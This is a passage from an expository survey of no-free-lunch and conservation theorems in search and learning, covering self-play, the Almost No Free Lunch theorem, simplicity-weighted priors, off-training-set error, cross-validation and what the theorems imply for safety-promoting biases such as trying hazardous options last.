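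The first exception describes functions so erratic that Alabert and colleagues see little use for them in modelling anything real. They show that measurability, a technical regularity condition, rules out such functions. If the scores also have finite variance, only the constant case remains. Conservation requires every pair of points to be equally correlated, however far apart, because one search may begin with a close pair and another with a distant pair. Measurability forces the correlation to approach 1 as the points come together, so it must be 1 for every pair, and all points must score the same.

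Rowe and colleagues argue instead that the failure in the continuous case comes from the language of probability, and they prove a version of the sharpened theorem for infinite sets that uses only symmetry. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a computer rounds continuous quantities to a finite number of values. Even then, nearby settings remain close together, and any tendency for them to have similar scores breaks block-uniformity. Alabert and colleagues' theorem requires conservation for all measures at once, so they leave open whether it could hold more widely for a single measure, such as the best score found.

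### Self-play

In self-play, programs play training games against each other to produce a champion, which then faces an outside opponent. Wolpert and Macready (2005), in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, proved that some methods of producing a champion are better than others even when every possible game is equally likely. They judge a champion by its guaranteed payoff, which is what it gets if the opponent makes the most damaging reply. The training scores alone do not determine this payoff.

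Their smallest example has two moves for the champion, two replies to each, and payoffs of ½ or 1, which makes sixteen possible games. If move 1 earned ½ against the second reply in training and move 2 earned 1, then move 1 guarantees only ½, while move 2 guarantees ½ or 1 depending on the untested reply, for an average of ¾. It is therefore better to pick the move with the better training record. When training always uses these two pairings, the guaranteed payoff averaged over all sixteen games is 11/16 under this rule and 9/16 under the opposite rule. Wolpert and Macready had found no such advantage in picking the option with the better record when choosing between two ordinary searches.

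The choice of training games matters too. Suppose each move has many possible replies and payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One method tests a single move against every reply, and another uses the same number of games to test many moves against one reply each. With a large number of replies, the first method's average guarantee is about 37% higher than that of a champion chosen without training, because testing every reply reveals the move's worst case. The second method gains almost nothing, since one good result is weak evidence about a move's worst case.

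Average performance is again equal across algorithms when there is no champion to evaluate. Wolpert and Macready argue that this applies to typical biological co-evolution, where species adapt to one another and performance depends only on what happens during the process, provided that no joint state recurs.

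## What remains when problems are restricted to simple ones

Conservation also fails because a computer has to be able to work out the scores, a reason unrelated to neighbouring options. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1998), in *Perhaps Not a Free Lunch But At Least a Free Appetizer*, argued that an average over all possible functions does not model real-life optimization. In *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001), they described more realistic scenarios based on complexity theory and argued that exact conservation is not possible in them. They also proved a weaker result that still holds, the Almost No Free Lunch theorem.

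### Problems that fit in a computer

McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, quotes Wegener's view that nobody optimizes a function without a fast way to compute its scores, a short description of it and some structure on its options. Jansen's lecture slides, *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics*, illustrate how much these requirements exclude, using problems whose options are strings of 40 bits and whose scores run from 0 to 255. There are about 2^(8.8 trillion) such problems, but only about 2^(8.6 billion) programs of up to one gigabyte that could compute the scores, so almost none of the problems can come up in practice.

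A problem's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that computes its scores. Streeter proved by counting that limiting this length breaks closure under permutation, the condition for exact conservation. In one problem within Jansen's example, each option's score is its last eight bits, which a very short program can compute. Relabelling the options produces almost 2^(8.8 trillion) different problems, far more than there are programs of a gigabyte or less. The set of all problems with such programs therefore contains this problem but not most of its relabellings, so it is not closed under permutation.

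Conservation can fail even when the limit is very high. For options of 32 bytes and scores of one byte, Streeter calculates that it fails under any limit from some tens of bytes up to about 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits, which is within a factor of about a hundred of the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Droste and colleagues had already proved that it fails for much simpler functions, such as those that a Boolean circuit of size three or less can compute. According to *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search* (2020), local search could outperform random guessing in Droste and colleagues' small example.

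These results concern the set of all problems below a limit, but some smaller sets of simple problems are still closed. The standard example is the set of *needle-in-a-haystack* problems, in which one option scores 1 and all the others score 0. If each option is 40 bits long, a program for such a problem needs only 40 bits for the needle's position, plus a few fixed instructions. Yet if every position is equally likely, every search needs about 550 billion tries on average to find the needle.

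### The Almost No Free Lunch theorem

Let the options be strings of n bits, where n is a multiple of 3, and let the scores run from 0 to N − 1. By the theorem, any problem f and any search algorithm A, even a randomized one, have at least N^(2^(n/3) − 1) altered versions of f that each differ from f on at most 2^(n/3) options. On each of these versions, A has at most a 2^(−n/3) chance of finding the best option within 2^(n/3) tries.

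Jansen gives a short proof, which looks for a place that A is unlikely to visit and puts a new best option there:

1. Run A on f. For each option x, let q(x) be the probability that A tries x within its first 2^(n/3) tries. Since A makes only that many tries, these probabilities add up to at most 2^(n/3).
2. Sort the options into groups by their first 2n/3 bits. This gives 2^(2n/3) groups of 2^(n/3) options each. The chance that A enters a group is at most the sum of q(x) over the options in it, so the chances for all the groups also add up to at most 2^(n/3).
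3. The average chance per group is therefore at most 2^(n/3) / 2^(2n/3) = 2^(−n/3), and at least one group has a chance no higher than this average.
4. In that group, give one option the score N, which is higher than any score in f, and give the others any scores from 0 to N − 1. Leave every score outside the group unchanged.

Until A enters the group, it receives the same scores as on f and so behaves the same way. Its chance of entering within 2^(n/3) tries is still at most 2^(−n/3), and it cannot find the new best option without entering. The other 2^(n/3) − 1 options in the group can each have any of N scores, which gives the number of altered problems in the theorem.

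Published statements of the theorem differ on which scores the altered problems may use. Jansen allows the extra score N, while Igel keeps the original range from 0 to N − 1. The proof works without the extra score if no option outside the chosen group scores N − 1, because N − 1 can then serve as the hidden maximum. But the proof can't work without it for every f. If all options in f score N − 1, changing 2^(n/3) of them still leaves almost all options with the top score, so blind random search nearly always finds one on its first try.

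For n = 30, there are 1,073,741,824 options in 1,048,576 groups of 1,024. Changing the scores in one suitable group, at most 1,024 of about a billion, produces a problem that A solves within 1,024 tries with probability at most 1/1,024, or just under 0.1%. Groups that A is unlikely to visit are common. If A is deterministic, it enters at most 1,024 groups in 1,024 tries and misses at least 1,047,552. If A is random, its chances of visiting each group add up to at most 1,024, so fewer than a tenth of the groups can have more than a 1% chance of a visit.

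The altered problems can also be almost as simple as f. By the theorem, exponentially many of them exceed f by only O(n), meaning an amount at most proportional to n, in evaluation time, circuit size and Kolmogorov complexity. When only one score is changed, a program for the altered problem can first check whether the option is the hidden one, return N if it is, and otherwise run the program for f. With n = 30, this requires 30 bits for the position and a fixed number of bits for the check. The group contains 1,024 possible positions, or 2^(n/3) in general, so the number of such problems grows exponentially with n. A complexity limit that exceeds f's complexity by this small amount therefore allows problems that A almost certainly fails to solve in the allotted tries.

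### How much a hidden optimum costs

Jansen concludes that an algorithm that is efficient on one function is necessarily inefficient on very many others, some of them not too different. "Very many" is a count, and the theorem does not give the probability of meeting one of these functions. When n = 30 and f has two possible scores, the theorem guarantees at least 2¹⁰²³ altered problems, a negligible fraction of the more than 2^(1 billion) problems on the same options.

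The loss also depends on how performance is measured. In the example, A has at least a 99.9% chance of getting exactly the same scores on the altered problem as on f. If it does, its best score is unchanged, but a better one now exists elsewhere. That is a large loss for someone who needs the best option, but almost no loss for someone satisfied with the scores A found before.

McDermott summarizes the theorem as showing that whenever an algorithm beats random search on one problem, random search beats it on another problem of similar complexity. The proof above does not show this for every algorithm. Blind random search almost always fails too, since it would find a single hidden option among a billion within 1,024 tries only about once in a million runs. A deterministic search that never enters the group does lose to blind search, but only by that one chance in a million.

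McDermott also describes *trap* problems, which lead a search away from the best option. He starts with a problem on which hill climbing, a search that moves to better neighbours, does well, and swaps the scores of the best and worst options. For example, if the score of a 30-bit string is the number of 1s in it, the swap gives all zeros a score of 30 and all ones a score of 0. Hill climbing then adds 1s until it has 29 and gets stuck, while hill descending removes 1s and reaches the string of zeros. The trap takes hardly any more code than the original, so a limit on complexity is unlikely to exclude one but not the other.

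Even here, hill climbing fails only if success means finding the maximum. It ends with a score of 29 after a few hundred tries, whereas blind search with 450 tries usually finds nothing above 23. McDermott finds the way such problems are constructed somewhat reassuring, and suspects that people will not meet them very often. The theorem neither supports nor contradicts this judgement about the world.

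### Each algorithm has its own hard problems

The theorem shows that every algorithm fails on some simple problems, though these may be different problems for different algorithms. The proof chooses a hiding place where A is unlikely to look, and another algorithm may look there first.

Suppose a developer changes a deterministic search on 30-bit options so that it tries hazardous options last. The theorem guarantees that both the original search and the changed one will fail on some simple problems, so this guarantee does not show that the change made the search worse. Within 1,024 tries on f, each search enters at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 groups, so neither enters at least 1,046,528 of them. Both searches miss an optimum hidden in any of those groups.

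The two searches do perform differently for some hiding places. If the original search tries a hazardous option early and the changed search does not, only the original finds an optimum hidden there in time. However, the changed search uses that try on another option, and only the changed search finds an optimum hidden there in time. As with the cautious and incautious searches on four options, the gains and losses cancel if all hiding places are equally likely. Otherwise the result depends on whether the best options tend to be hazardous or safe, which a limit on complexity does not determine.

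### Weighting problems by simplicity

A limit on complexity treats all problems below it alike. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, studied a distribution that favours simple problems without excluding complex ones. Under this *universal distribution*, the probability of a problem f is

P(f) = c × 2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f and c makes the probabilities add up to one. Each additional bit of complexity halves the probability. Up to a constant factor, the same distribution results from feeding random coin flips to a general-purpose computer as its program. Everitt and colleagues argue that it suits someone who assumes only that some unknown program generated the problem.

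They proved that search algorithms differ under this distribution once there are enough options. Consider two needle problems, one with the needle at the first option and the other with it at an option that has no short description. A fixed program describes the first problem however many options there are. With 2³⁰ options, some needle problem requires at least 29 bits, and this minimum grows as options are added. Each score occurs equally often in both problems, so exact conservation would require them to have the same probability. With enough options their probabilities must differ, so exact conservation fails. Everitt and colleagues prove the same result for the number of tries needed to find the maximum, a measure that people often care about.

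The advantage is limited. For any search algorithm that a computer can run, a short program can simulate it on every problem and output the one on which the algorithm does worst. This program contains only the algorithm and some fixed instructions, so its length does not grow with the number of options. The worst problem therefore always has at least a fixed share of the total probability. On that problem the search finds the maximum only on its last try, so its average number of tries must grow in proportion to the number of options.

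A second proof covers all search strategies, including ones that no computer could run. The needle problems together always have at least a fixed share of the probability, spread evenly over all positions. Every strategy needs at least (|X| + 1)/2 tries on average to find such a needle, where |X| is the number of options. Blind random search also needs a number of tries proportional to |X|, so the best possible search can beat it only by a constant factor.

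That factor may be enormous. Everitt and colleagues note that, for an algorithm with a 100-bit description, the constant in their first result is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and they warn against overstating the result. Suppose evenly spread needle problems have a total probability of one in a million, and a search solves every other problem on its first try. With 2³⁰ options, the needles alone add about 537 tries to the average. With 2⁶⁰ options, they add about 576 billion. The average grows without limit as options are added, but the search still succeeds on its first try at least 999,999 times in a million. The free lunch is small in that it does not change how the average grows, but a user might find it very large.

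Needle problems and the Almost No Free Lunch theorem both rely on the fact that a position can be much easier to describe than to find. Describing one of 2ⁿ positions takes n bits, while finding it by trial takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ tries on average. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone cannot measure how hard a function is to optimize, in contrast to learning from data, where methods that weight hypotheses by simplicity are optimal in a certain theoretical sense.

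### Knowing the form of the problem

Knowing the kind of simple problem can help far more than knowing only that it is simple. Jansen gives the example of scores that are a constant plus a weight for each bit that is 1 and a weight for each pair of bits that are both 1. A search can find the constant by trying the string of all zeros, the n single weights by trying each string with one 1, and the pair weights by trying each string with two 1s. It can then calculate the best string and try it. For n = 30, this takes 1 + 30 + 435 + 1 = 467 tries out of about a billion possible strings, whatever the weights are. The calculation may take very long because the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases quickly), but elapsed time does not count in conservation theorems.

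The Almost No Free Lunch theorem still applies to this search. The search fails if a new maximum is hidden at a string with three or more 1s, but no choice of weights can describe the resulting problem. Someone can rule that problem out if they know that the scores have this form, but not if they know only that the problem has a short program.

*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) measures how much search such knowledge saves on individual problems, rather than on average over problems. It considers searches for a short program that generates a given sequence of symbols, where the only feedback is how much of the sequence each candidate reproduces. In one example, the program has k unknown fields with two plausible values each, and every candidate except the correct one scores zero. For k = 30, a search by score takes about 537 million tries on average. Reading the first term of the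 sequence instead reveals all the fields after a few arithmetic operations per field.

Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of structural knowledge built into a search by score can at most halve the number of candidates left to score. One condition is that the score shows only whether a candidate reproduces the sequence exactly. Methods that infer structure without using the score can avoid this limit, but they may miss programs outside the forms they can recognize. Silva's own system combines the two approaches and found a generating program for 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences. Silva also proves that some of these misses are unavoidable if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. In that case, every polynomial-time method fails on almost all of some family of sequences, even though each sequence in the family has a short, fast program.

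## The corresponding theorems for learning from data

The theorems so far concern which option a search should try next. Training includes such a search, but the finished model will also receive inputs outside its training data, and the score that guided the search does not measure its answers to those inputs. Two models can fit the data equally well and disagree about every new input. According to Wolpert, a search keeps adding to its data to find the best option, while a learner estimates the whole function from a fixed set of data. Learning therefore has its own conservation theorems.

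### Three known answers and one unknown

The sixteen functions on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are enough to show the result. Suppose a learner is given the correct answers for 00, 01 and 10 and has to predict the answer for 11. Whatever the three answers are, exactly two functions fit them, and those two give different answers for 11. In the table, the majority learner predicts the more common of the answers it was given, and the minority learner predicts the less common one.

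| Answers seen | Functions that fit | Majority learner is right on | Minority learner is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0000, 0001 | 0000 | 0001 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0010, 0011 | 0010 | 0011 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0100, 0101 | 0100 | 0101 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0110, 0111 | 0111 | 0110 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1000, 1001 | 1000 | 1001 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1010, 1011 | 1011 | 1010 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1100, 1101 | 1101 | 1100 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1110, 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

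Each learner is right on eight functions and wrong on eight. The same is true of all 256 possible learners (a choice of two predictions in each of eight rows), because either prediction matches one function in its row and misses the other. Every learner therefore has an average error of ½ over the sixteen functions, the same as guessing by coin toss.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version in which someone guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible ways of guessing. Each way of guessing is right every day in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every day in one. As with search, all the methods therefore have the same distribution of results as well as the same average.

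### The theorem and its conditions

Schaffer's conservation law is the same result with performance measured relative to guessing, so that every learner's total is zero. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a more general theorem. Let f be the target function, which gives the true answer for each input, and let h be the hypothesis that a learner produces from its training data. A loss function L sets the penalty for predicting h(x) when the true answer is f(x). The off-training-set error is the average loss on inputs that were not in the training data:

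C = Σ π(x) L(h(x), f(x)) / Σ π(x)

Both sums run over the unseen inputs, and π(x) is the probability of meeting input x. P(C | f, m) is the probability that a learner has error C on target f after m examples. The theorem is that the sum of P(C | f, m) over all targets f is the same for every learner.

The distribution π can be anything, but the loss function has to be *homogeneous*. As Schurz (2023) explains in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, this means that for each possible loss, the number of true answers that produce it must be the same whatever the prediction. Zero-one loss, which is 1 for any mistake and 0 for a correct answer, is homogeneous. Squared error is not, and this can favor some learners. If the true answer is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the average loss is 2/3 for predicting 1 and 5/3 for predicting 0, so a learner that always predicts the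 middle value has an advantage. In a working paper, Wolpert (1995) accepted that such differences exist, but added that every learner still does no better on average than a "randomized" version of itself, so the advantage doesn't support its way of using the data.

Schurz considers homogeneity too strict for graded predictions, since it forbids treating a forecast of 0.9 as better than one of 0.1 when the event happens. A weaker condition requires each prediction to have the same total loss across the possible true answers. If a forecast p has a loss of 1 − p when the event happens and p when it does not, the total is always 1. All learners then still have the same average loss, but those whose forecasts stay near ½ have fewer very good and very bad results.

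A penalty designed for safety can violate even the weaker condition. Suppose the answer 1 means that an input is dangerous, and that the penalty is 10 for missing a danger and 1 for a false alarm. Averaged over the sixteen functions, the penalty on input 11 is 0.5 for a learner that always predicts danger there and 5 for one that never does. The cautious learner does better on average, without any assumption that dangers are common.

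The theorem also requires that the choice of training examples does not depend on the answers outside the training set. A curator who deletes every dangerous example violates this. If 11 is missing from the data because it is dangerous, a learner designed to use the curator's rule can infer the answer for 11 from its absence.

Equal performance requires a more symmetric distribution over functions in learning than in search. Suppose a function has the answer 1 for exactly one of its four inputs, and each input is equally likely to be that one. This distribution is block-uniform, so all searches perform equally well. But a learner that has seen three answers can work out the fourth, which is 1 if the others are all 0 and 0 otherwise. For all learners to perform equally well, the two functions in each row of the table must be equally likely. If this must hold whichever input is unseen, any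 two functions that differ in a single answer must be equally likely. Changing one answer at a time can turn any function into any other, so all sixteen must be equally likely.

### When test inputs repeat training inputs

Most learning theory measures error over all inputs, including those in the training data. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) objects that this mixes two abilities, recalling known answers and generalizing to new ones. He regards off-training-set error as a tool for separating the two, rather than as the right or wrong way to measure performance.

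In the four-input example, suppose the test input is equally likely to be any of the four. Even when all sixteen functions are equally likely, a learner that remembers its three known answers has an average error of 1/8, compared with ½ for one that guesses every time.

*Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (Baxter, 1999) argues that this makes the theorem largely irrelevant. If the test distribution is fixed in advance, excluding every possible training input means that training and test inputs come from separate sets. Baxter compares this to training a network on handwritten characters and testing it on faces. He argues that the theorem's conclusion no longer holds if the two distributions overlap at all, even when there are so many inputs that repeats almost never occur.

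He is right that exact equality fails, but the gap can be very small. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound by Roos and colleagues for inputs made of k binary features, all equally likely. With n training examples, the two kinds of error differ on average by at most n × 2⁻ᵏ. For a million examples with 40 features each, that is less than one in a million. If all targets were equally likely, a learner that remembered every training example would still be wrong almost exactly half the time. The stronger objection to the theorem is that it weights all targets equally.

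### Whether gains and losses really match

Rao and colleagues accepted Schaffer's law as mathematics but thought his measure of performance was zero more or less by definition. The measure is a sum over possible worlds, and for any unseen case it gives equal weight to a world in which the answer is 0 and one in which it is 1. They called a world with that distribution "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If the sum is instead weighted by probability, as they proposed, gains and losses match only if certain symmetries hold, and they saw no prior reason to expect those symmetries.

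In the example, suppose that 0000 and 1111 each have a probability of 25% and the other fourteen functions share the remaining 50% equally. The majority learner is right about input 11 roughly 71% of the time and the minority learner 29%. The majority learner is still wrong on half of the functions, but those functions come up less often.

Wolpert replies, as he and Macready did for search, that all learners again perform equally well when averaged over all distributions. Schurz answers that weighting all distributions equally is itself a uniform assumption, one level up. If an event has an unknown probability p and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average probability is ½, the same as under the original uniform distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that anyone who claims all learners are equivalent has to justify the weighting behind the claim, and that Wolpert has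 not done so.

They defend a weaker statement that needs no weighting. For any learner that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, for any learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a target on which its expected error over all inputs is at least ¼ and another learner's is zero. This supports the existence reading of the safety claim, under which a biased system must lose somewhere, but not the average or deployment readings.

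### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that the theorems misdescribe most standard methods. In the theorems, a learner is a rule that turns data into predictions. Many actual methods also need a *model* as input, which is the set of hypotheses the user considers worth testing, sometimes with a probability for each. The model contains the inductive bias, and the method can be good or bad relative to that model.

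Their main example is *empirical risk minimization*, which picks the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose the model contains F hypotheses, and the n training examples and the test cases all come independently from the same source. The expected error of the chosen hypothesis is then at most √(ln F / 2n) above that of the best one in the model, whatever the source. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points. The opposite rule, which picks the hypothesis with the most training mistakes, has an expected error within 1.9 points of the worst one's.

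The opposite rule can therefore never win by more than about 3.7 points, while the sensible rule may win by nearly 100. The conservation theorem still holds because it gives most of its weight to targets that look like noise. Every hypothesis in the model has an error close to ½ on those targets, so the choice between the rules hardly matters there. The sensible rule therefore wins by a lot on a few targets and loses by a little on many. Wolpert explicitly allows this pattern, though he was not discussing these two rules.

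This defence fits neural networks less well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that a large network can represent almost any continuous function, so the set of possible networks is much too broad to express a useful bias. Much of the bias seems to come from stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which tends to find simple solutions among the billions that fit the data perfectly. This makes it hard to separate the model from the method in such systems.

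### Cross-validation

One of Wolpert's examples is *cross-validation*, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. A scientist using it sets aside part of the data, trains each candidate method on the rest, and picks the one that best predicts the part set aside. Wolpert imagines a second scientist who picks the one that predicts it worst. If their lists of candidates are fixed, both procedures are learners, so the theorem applies and neither is better on average over all targets. He admits that targets favouring the second scientist are hard to construct.

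In the four-input example, cross-validation can choose between the majority learner and the minority learner by hiding each of the three known answers in turn and testing which learner predicts it from the other two. If those two differ, each learner gets half a mistake. When all three answers agree, the majority learner has the better record. When one differs, the minority learner does, because only hiding the differing answer separates the learners, and the minority learner predicts it correctly. Cross-validation therefore predicts the fourth answer correctly for the eight functions with an even number of 1s, and the opposite procedure does so for the other eight.

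Wolpert concludes that using cross-validation requires an assumption about how the candidates relate to the targets that occur in the world, and that nobody has formalized this assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that if each of k candidates trains on half of n examples and the other half is used to choose between them, the expected error is at most √(ln k / n) above that of the best candidate. For 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.1 percentage points. No comparable guarantee exists for the opposite procedure. Wolpert objects that such results hold the target fixed and average over possible data sets, whereas a user has one data set and does not know the target. But he allowed in his 1995 paper that cross-validation may do better in worst-case comparisons.

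The two positions are compatible. Cross-validation is guaranteed to find a good candidate only if there is one, and the guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the data. That assumption is the weak point for safety. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the doors in the training mazes are all red, so cross-validation on held-out training mazes could not distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things.

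### Which theorem covers which bias

Which theorem applies to a safety-promoting bias depends on the step the bias changes, and some steps fall under none of them. The search theorems do not strictly cover gradient descent, because it uses the slope of the score as well as the score. The theorems also do not cover a fixed list of banned words, which involves neither search nor learning, but the learning theorems do cover a guardrail trained on examples of harmful text. The result of Montañez and colleagues has the widest scope because they treat learning as a kind of search.

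| Theorem | Training process | Trained agent | Safety biases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average performance in search (Wolpert and Macready; exact condition by Igel and Toussaint) | Choosing which parameter settings to try, using only their scores | Choosing which actions or plans to examine, using only their scores | Trying hazardous options last |
| Almost No Free Lunch (Droste and colleagues) | The same search, when the problem is simple to describe | The same search, when the problem is simple to describe | Trying hazardous options last |
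| Equal off-training-set error (Schaffer; Wolpert) | Generalizing from training data to new inputs | Only if the agent keeps learning from examples | Preferring harmless hypotheses among those that fit the data |
| Conservation of bias (Montañez and colleagues) | Favouring some hypotheses over others | Favouring some actions over others | Either kind, measured by the chance of hitting a chosen target |

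## What the theorems imply for a safety-promoting bias

Safety does not appear in any of these theorems, so what they imply for a safety-promoting bias depends on how we represent safety. It could be part of the score, a rule about which options to try, a guarantee about the worst case, or a second objective alongside usefulness. The derivations below apply the theorems to each case. Results without a cited source do not come from the published papers.

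### Safety as part of the score

Scores can come from any finite set, so a single score can record both usefulness and harm. Suppose each option is useful or useless, and harmful or harmless. There are then four possible scores, so with four options there are 4⁴ = 256 problems. The number of harmful tries and the number of useful options found are both performance measures, because we can compute each from the sequence of scores.

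The theorem applies to harm and usefulness separately. Over the 256 problems, any search that makes two tries picks one harmful option on average and finds at least one useful option on three quarters of the problems. By Wolpert's equation for performance inside and outside a set of problems, a search that makes ten fewer harmful tries than its rival on some set must make ten more on the rest, while its usefulness over all 256 problems stays the same.

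Usefulness also has a fixed total across the 256 problems, but one search can beat another on both safety and usefulness on some of them. On 16 problems, option 00 is useful and harmless while option 11 is useless and harmful. After one try on these problems, a search that starts with 00 is ahead of one that starts with 11 on both measures. The search that starts with 11 makes up both deficits on the other 240. The theorem therefore does not set a rate at which safety trades against usefulness.

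Under the no-free-lunch theorems, any measure that combines safety and performance has the same average for every search, so no search balances the two better than another on average. For example, every search finds a useful option in its first two tries, with neither try harmful, on exactly 48 of the 256 problems.

Conservation therefore limits safety as much as it limits usefulness. Suppose exactly one of the four options is harmful, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Any search that tries two different options will then hit the harmful one half the time. Igel and Toussaint's formula for the average number of tries needed to find a good option also applies to a harmful one, and gives an average of (4 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2.5 tries to hit it. Searching more carefully does not help, because the search discovers harm only by causing it, and its harmless tries do not show which remaining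 option is harmful.

Where conservation holds, no agent is safer than another on average. If one agent causes less harm than another over enough situations to rule out luck, those situations must come from a distribution on which conservation fails. So if a safety measure works in deployment, the deployment distribution does not meet the theorem's condition, and the theorem cannot be used to show that the measure reduces performance there.

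If usefulness is conserved but harm is not, a search can avoid harm without becoming less useful. Suppose the harmful option is nearly always 11, while the useful options follow no pattern and have no connection to harm. Every search then finds useful options equally fast, including one that leaves 11 until last. If the useful options do follow a pattern, searches may differ, and leaving 11 until last could help or hurt, but the theorem does not imply that it hurts.

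### Safety as a choice of what to try

Trying certain options may also cause harm that the score doesn't measure. Suppose option 11 is hazardous and exactly one of the four options scores 1. As before, the cautious search tries 11 last and the incautious search tries it first. Both stop when they find the option that scores 1.

Let p be the probability that the hazardous option is the one that scores 1, with the remaining probability shared equally among the other three. The cautious search needs 2 + 2p tries on average, and the incautious search needs 3 − 2p.

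| Chance that 11 scores 1 | Average tries, cautious | Average tries, incautious | Chance that the cautious search tries 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 | 10% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 70% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 70% |

The incautious search always tries 11. In the middle row, all four options are equally likely to score 1, so the distribution is block-uniform. Trying 11 last takes no more tries on average in that row, and it avoids the hazard three times out of four. In the first row, the cautious search is faster as well as safer. In the last row, it is slower by 1.8 tries because the hazardous option is usually the one that scores 1.

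Suppose exactly one of N options is good and one is hazardous, and the hazardous option has probability p of being the good one. Trying the hazardous option last rather than first adds pN − 1 tries on average, so the cautious order is slower only if the hazardous option is more likely than the average option to be the good one. With 1,000 options and p = 1%, which is ten times the average, the cautious order adds nine tries to an average of about 496.

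Whether hazardous options tend to be good ones is an empirical question, and the answer varies by task. The quickest way down a mountain may well be the most dangerous, but toxic ingredients rarely improve a recipe.

A stricter search might never try 11. Its first three tries are identical to the cautious search's, so when all four options are equally likely to score 1, the ban does not lower average performance over those tries. On the fourth try, the cautious search would try 11, but the stricter search has no options left and fails on one of the four problems. In a large set of options, the ban may not lower average performance until much later. A search that bans half of 2³⁰ options does as well on average as any other search until it has made about 537 million tries.

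A similar result holds for learning. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for 00, 01 and 10, and an answer of 1 means that an input is dangerous. If the learner always predicts that 11 is dangerous, it is wrong on eight of the sixteen functions, like every other learner. But it is wrong whenever an unseen input is safe, so its error rate is 90% if only 10% of unseen inputs are dangerous, and 10% if 90% are.

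### Worst-case guarantees

People who work on safety often care more about the worst case than the average. For deterministic searches, conservation applies to the worst case too: each search reaches any given level of performance on the same number of problems, so all of them have the same worst result over all problems. AISafety.info quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who considers worst-case problems too easy to be interesting because a brute-force search already "satisfies the criterion of worst-case optimality".

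Two searches with equal total performance can still differ when we compare them on one problem at a time. The first may beat the second by a certain margin on at least one problem, while the second never beats the first by that much. Wolpert and Macready call this a *head-to-head minimax distinction*. Because the totals are equal, the second search must win by smaller margins on more problems.

For example, suppose that a score of 1 now marks an accident for the two fixed orders, and that performance is the number of safe tries before the first accident. The cautious search now does better on the four problems where it was slower to find a 1, by up to three safe tries. The incautious search does better on seven problems, but by only one safe try each time.

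The cautious search often does slightly worse than a less cautious one, and occasionally does much better by avoiding a large loss. If all sixteen problems are equally likely, these differences cancel exactly, and the two searches perform equally well on average.

If 1 marks a prize instead of an accident, the advantage reverses. Leaving an option until last protects a search from an accident there, but also makes it slow to find a prize.

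Penalizing early accidents more heavily does not give either search a better average score across all the problems, because the weighted score is still a performance measure and conservation applies to it. Each search has an accident on its first try on eight of the sixteen problems. The advantage appears only when we compare what the two searches would have done on the same problem.

Wolpert and Macready's own example has three options, three possible scores (call them low, medium and high) and two tries:

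- The first search starts with option 1. It then tries option 2 if the score was low or medium, and option 3 if it was high.
- The second search starts with option 2. It then tries option 1 if the score was low, and option 3 if it was medium.

If the three options score low, medium and high in that order, the first search finds low and medium, while the second finds medium and high. No problem swaps these results. So if we give a search 2 points for finding medium and high, 0 for low and medium, and 1 for anything else, the second search outscores the first by two points on one problem, and the first never outscores it by two.

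Wolpert and Macready proved that such distinctions cannot arise when the two searches have tried no options in common, as with two hill climbers that start far apart. In 1997 they did not know how common the distinctions were, or whether any existed when performance is measured by the best score found. Wolpert later speculated that the distinctions might explain why people are right to prefer cross-validation to its opposite. They might also justify some safety-promoting biases, but nobody can yet say in general which ones.

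### Safety as a second objective

Engineers often treat safety and performance as separate objectives, as a bridge designer does with strength and weight. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The results of the options that no other option dominates make up the *Pareto front*. If the front contains more than one result, moving from one to another means giving up some of one objective to gain some of another.

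Corne and Knowles (2003), in *No Free Lunch and Free Leftovers Theorems for Multiobjective Optimisation Problems*, confirmed that conservation holds for problems with several objectives. They also proved that it holds for the set of all problems that share a given Pareto front, whatever the front's shape. This matters for safety because the front's shape determines whether making a system safer makes it less useful.

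Consider two problems with four options each, where each option has a score for usefulness and a score for safety:

| Problem | Scores of the four options (usefulness, safety) | Pareto front |
|---|---|---|
| Strict trade-off | (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 3) | All four |
| No trade-off | (3, 3), (2, 2), (1, 1), (0, 0) | Only (3, 3) |

In the first problem, each extra point of safety lowers usefulness by a point, while in the second, the safest option is also the most useful. Relabelling the options in every possible way turns each problem into a closed set of 24 problems, and conservation holds on both sets. On either set, every search needs 2.5 tries on average to find the safest option. Conservation is compatible with both a strict trade-off and no trade-off, so it is not evidence about which the real world resembles.

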